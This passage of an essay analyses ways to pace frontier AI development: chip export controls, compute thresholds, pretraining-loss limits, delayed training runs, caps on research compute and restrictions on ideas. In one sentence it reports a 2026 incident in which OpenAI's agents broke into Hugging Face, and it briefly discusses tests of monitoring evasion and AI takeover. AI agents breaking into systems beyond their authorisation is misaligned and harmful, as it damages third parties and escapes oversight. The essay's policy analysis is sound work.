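Chips are easier to control than money because only a few companies can make the advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, but Chinese laboratories could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

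The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A one-year interval would halve its pace of progress if each release brings the same improvement. Under Greenblatt's formula, which raises experimental compute to the power 0.45, the pace of software progress halves when a company loses about 79 percent of its experimental compute and keeps all its researchers. Moonshot's forecast is therefore believable if most of its computing is abroad, though it is only a forecast, and the company wants the rule dropped.

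The rule could have provided the clean test that company accounts don't, since it changes the supply of chips for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is, but a second restriction arrived at almost the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, and that the two measures are delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from the American government and American rivals.

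Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else has paid for. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, warned that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, the average slowdown won't show whether chips or distillation mattered more. Comparing laboratories might, if some relied mainly on overseas chips and others mainly on distillation.

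Older evidence suggests that chip controls slow a laboratory without stopping it. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Meta's took 30.8 million on the better H100, yet DeepSeek's performed at least as well. The elevenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many people think Llama 3.1 was unusually inefficient, but it still shows that good methods can save a lot of computing time.

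DeepSeek's chief executive said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the bans on advanced chips instead. Chips were the company's scarce input at that time, and more revenue or investment would not have removed the shortage. Sanderson and colleagues also expect hardware limits to affect the largest advances most, since innovations like the transformer need a lot of compute to show their full benefit.

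A moratorium on new data centres would have a narrower effect than its supporters may expect. It would limit growth in training and paid use, but companies would keep the chips they already have. Engineers could still improve the tools around existing models without training anything.

### Thresholds for single training runs

A compute threshold applies rules to any model that takes more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. The American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk.

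Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and most developers never come near the limit. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only as a first filter, to pick out models that warrant notification and testing. The tests would then help decide which safeguards a model needs, and regulators would update the threshold as technology changed.

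Training compute has become a less accurate way to decide which models to regulate. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training data, so regulators have to decide which computation to count. If they counted only the compute used to train a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, they would miss most of the compute that went into producing it.

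McCandlish raised a simpler problem when he disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He warned that this threshold alone can miss strong models, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He added that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

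Anthropic expects the lower number to affect it more than most companies, because it believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible, though a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months can also afford compliance more easily than most.

Even the lower threshold will go out of date quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer could reach it with 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. At Scher's catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year, that would take seven to ten months. Those rates include distillation, which matters here because a regulator needs to know about a dangerous model however its developer made it. A tenfold reduction in the threshold therefore probably restores coverage for about a year.

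The same disclosure bears on plans to monitor large computer clusters. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish new algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly three months on 30,000 of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 3,000 chips for the same period. Inspectors would have to find clusters much smaller than those leading companies now build, and even smaller ones after each published improvement. Training some of Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, so the plan might not fail as soon as backslashN fears.

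### Limits on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting what comes out of pretraining instead of the compute that goes in. The measure is perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss. If a model gives the correct next fragment of a text a probability p, then

loss on that fragment = −log p

and the pretraining loss is the average over text that the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

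Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from a single process of prediction. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A loss limit has an important advantage over a FLOP threshold because it would apply whether a company reached it through a larger budget or a better algorithm. Regulators would not have to know whether money or insight had produced the improvement.

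OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own source code to support the proposal. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the companies set a limit 0.05 below the current best loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the new rate, instead of more than two years at the old one.

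The change may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a similar concern from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. The sample is also all computer code, so a model could do better on it by learning more about programming without improving as much at other things.

In his reply, Kaplan supports sharing this information but opposes basing a single limit on it. His main objection is that a model with a higher loss can still be very capable, even though a low loss guarantees some minimum ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and about 0.90 for the more capable o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz also finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss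 hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly three years of progress, including the whole shift to reasoning models.

Kaplan also worries that companies might respond by training smaller base models and compensating with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Each company measures loss in its own way, so a loss of 0.89 at one company isn't equivalent to 0.89 at another.

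Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors working in the laboratories would check the results. This approach would have caught o3. However, developers may not learn from a capability score that a model is over the limit until they have built it, whereas they can forecast loss from small runs and stop before they cross a limit.

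Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones. A company might also replace next-word prediction with a different training objective, and it would be hard to tell whether that was cheating or research.

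They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's article doesn't provide for. Differences between companies' texts worry them less than they worry Kaplan, because a third party could assemble a shared test set. They are more worried about what companies could do while staying under the limit. Existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then get around a cap on pretraining.

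Unused algorithmic improvements would also accumulate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and a limit holds for six months, companies will have methods about 3.2 times as efficient as those in their released models. The companies could apply these methods all at once when the limit ends, or a thief could do so earlier. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and they think a delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

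### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

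So small a figure looks like a mistake, but a simple calculation can produce it. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the wait. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, six weeks of research makes the postponed run about 30 percent more efficient, so the model arrives late but is better than it would have been. What the company loses for good is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would make research s times as fast, then

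lasting delay = 42 days × (1 − 1/s)

A model that speeds up research by 6 percent gives a lasting delay of 2.4 days. One that speeds it up by 28 percent, roughly the gain from five ECI points at 5 percent per point, gives about nine days. The actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic can use the spare chips for experiments and keep improving its current model with reinforcement learning. Rivals' continued work shortens it too, since the date when dangerous capabilities first appear depends on whichever company develops them first.

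The delay would approach the full six weeks only if research could hardly advance without the new model, for example because each large run taught researchers something they needed for the next one. Neither account suggests this is true of Anthropic now, since customers keep paying for existing models and researchers can keep having ideas. The six weeks may still be valuable for improving security, which was the stated purpose.

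Amodei has also proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. By the same formula, waiting 60 days to use a model that speeds up research by 28 percent would delay research by about 13 days. This modest delay would recur with each new model, but the wait would leave time to test a system before it helps build its successor.

### Limits on research compute

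A limit on research compute would restrict experiments that could continue if companies only postponed a training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would set such a limit. They wanted cuts to the compute it covers to slow AI, and they wanted a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabeling work and that experts could apply without much disagreement.

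Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition of capabilities work than the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. Under theirs, companies can still use compute for safety research and outsiders can still use the models. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI, but they treat any activity that needs little computation as negligible.

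That last choice makes sense under the commercial account but is risky under the insight account. In 2017, the eight chips that trained Google's larger transformer would have cost roughly $1,000 to rent. An inspector following this definition today could reasonably ignore a project of that size. If the next important idea also starts with a small project, a limit would affect it only once someone needed a large experiment to test whether it still worked at scale.

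*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the approach into a specific plan. A company would log each job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement. An independent auditor would check the published totals. The company would then move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

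Their illustrative company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap cuts that share by more than three-quarters. With Greenblatt's weights, software progress would fall to about 52 percent of its old pace if the cut affected only experiments. An intelligence explosion that was 13 months away would then come about a year later, close to their estimate. As AI does more of the research, a limit on compute also limits the supply of researchers. If AI systems did all the research labour and lost the same share of their chips, progress would fall to about 23 percent of its old pace.

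Reinvestment could erode part of the cap's effect. Larsen and Dean would send most of the freed chips to paying customers, and the company could use that revenue to buy more chips. If its total compute triples every year, 15 percent of the total will equal the original amount of research compute after about 16 months. Progress would still be slower than with no cap, but a cap on total chip-hours would hold up better than one on a percentage. The company could also move its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

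Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year preparing something more durable. Their estimate also depends on how much experiments contribute to AI progress. If Tadepalli is right that extra experimental compute caused a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, the cap would be a powerful tool. It would be less effective if skilled researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments.

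Verification would be necessary even for rules that don't mention compute. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic had proposed in September that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Detailed logs would contain much of what a rival wants to know, so the auditors would need very good security.

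### Restrictions on ideas

Controlling access to ideas would do the most to slow or steer AI if the insight account is right. If no other group would find a method for ten years, it is worth keeping secret. But the case histories suggest that most methods don't stay exclusive nearly that long. Even o1's method, which was kept secret, had published counterparts within four months, because the product showed that the approach worked.

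Physics offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements showing that pure graphite could sustain a chain reaction. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered. It was unusually easy to maintain, since it covered a single result known to a few people who feared the same enemy. AI insights would probably be harder to keep secret, because researchers change employers often and work in competing countries.

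Companies already restrict ideas for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. A public restriction would have to go further and stop people from making certain discoveries. Larsen and colleagues want to pair a loss limit with limits on pretraining research, so that unused methods don't accumulate. Sanderson and colleagues also want oversight to cover algorithmic research, and possibly to guide it.

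An inspector would find it hard to tell which research to stop. Even RLHF, which made ChatGPT possible, came partly from a safety researcher. A run in the NanoGPT contest costs about 40 cents, so a government can't watch everyone who can run such experiments. Large tests are much easier to find. Many innovations bring little or no benefit until training runs are large, as Davidson points out, so a limit on large experiments would keep researchers from learning which innovations work. Using controls on chips to limit large experiments is probably the most enforceable way to restrict ideas.

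Secrecy does harm beyond slowing progress. Universities would be less able to check companies' claims, and a few companies would know far more than the governments supposed to regulate them. Mistakes would also last longer. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on model size after OpenAI published it, and because both laboratories had described their methods, Porian's group could later work out why they disagreed. Mistakes in safety research would persist too, although someone who only wants AI to slow down might welcome uncorrected mistakes in other work.

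### Steering

Steering means changing which abilities improve, whatever the overall speed. Commercial demand already does this. Coding agents, for example, have paying customers and results that a computer can check, so companies have the money and the means to improve them. Research funding can support work that has no customers yet, as it did with AlexNet and AlphaGo.

Under the commercial account, the best way to steer AI is to change what customers will pay for. A government could promise to buy systems that pass strict security tests, or make developers liable for certain kinds of harm. The sums would have to be large, since a $1 billion purchase would be about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $68 billion. A purchase of that size could still matter in a neglected area, where it would pay for a lot of practice tasks and expert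 answers.

Under the insight account, funders should support many researchers with different approaches and accept that most will find nothing. These grants cost little compared with a company's compute bill, but they are slow to produce results, and funders cannot control who benefits. RLHF, for example, made models easier to direct but also much easier to sell.

Either kind of steering works better for some abilities than for others. The same pretraining supports programming, medicine and persuasion, so a buyer who pays for a better base model improves all of them. Reinforcement learning gives developers more choice, since they decide which tasks the model practises. Monitoring and security research can also get a larger share of compute directly. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, research outside capabilities grows from 4 to 11 percent of the total. If Greenblatt's weights apply to that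 research, it would proceed about 1.6 times as fast with the same staff.

### The case for and against intervening

If commercial reinvestment sets the pace, limits on money and chips should have fairly predictable effects, so a government could slow AI gradually, watch what happens and adjust. But these limits also take away things people want, since chips withheld from researchers may also be unavailable to hospitals and software companies. A country that acts alone may lose customers to foreign rivals, and its safety researchers may end up studying weaker models than the ones that matter.

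If insight drives progress, interventions are harder to design. Limits on spending could be very expensive and still not affect when the next important idea arrives. If that idea is far away, there may be no urgent reason to accept the expense. If it is close, governments might get no warning and would have to act before the danger was visible.

The choice of intervention also matters more under the insight account. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips, and the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Whoever then finds a much better method can run it on nearly 11 times as many chips as before the pause. A limit on chips would avoid that buildup, and it would also slow progress if the commercial account is right.
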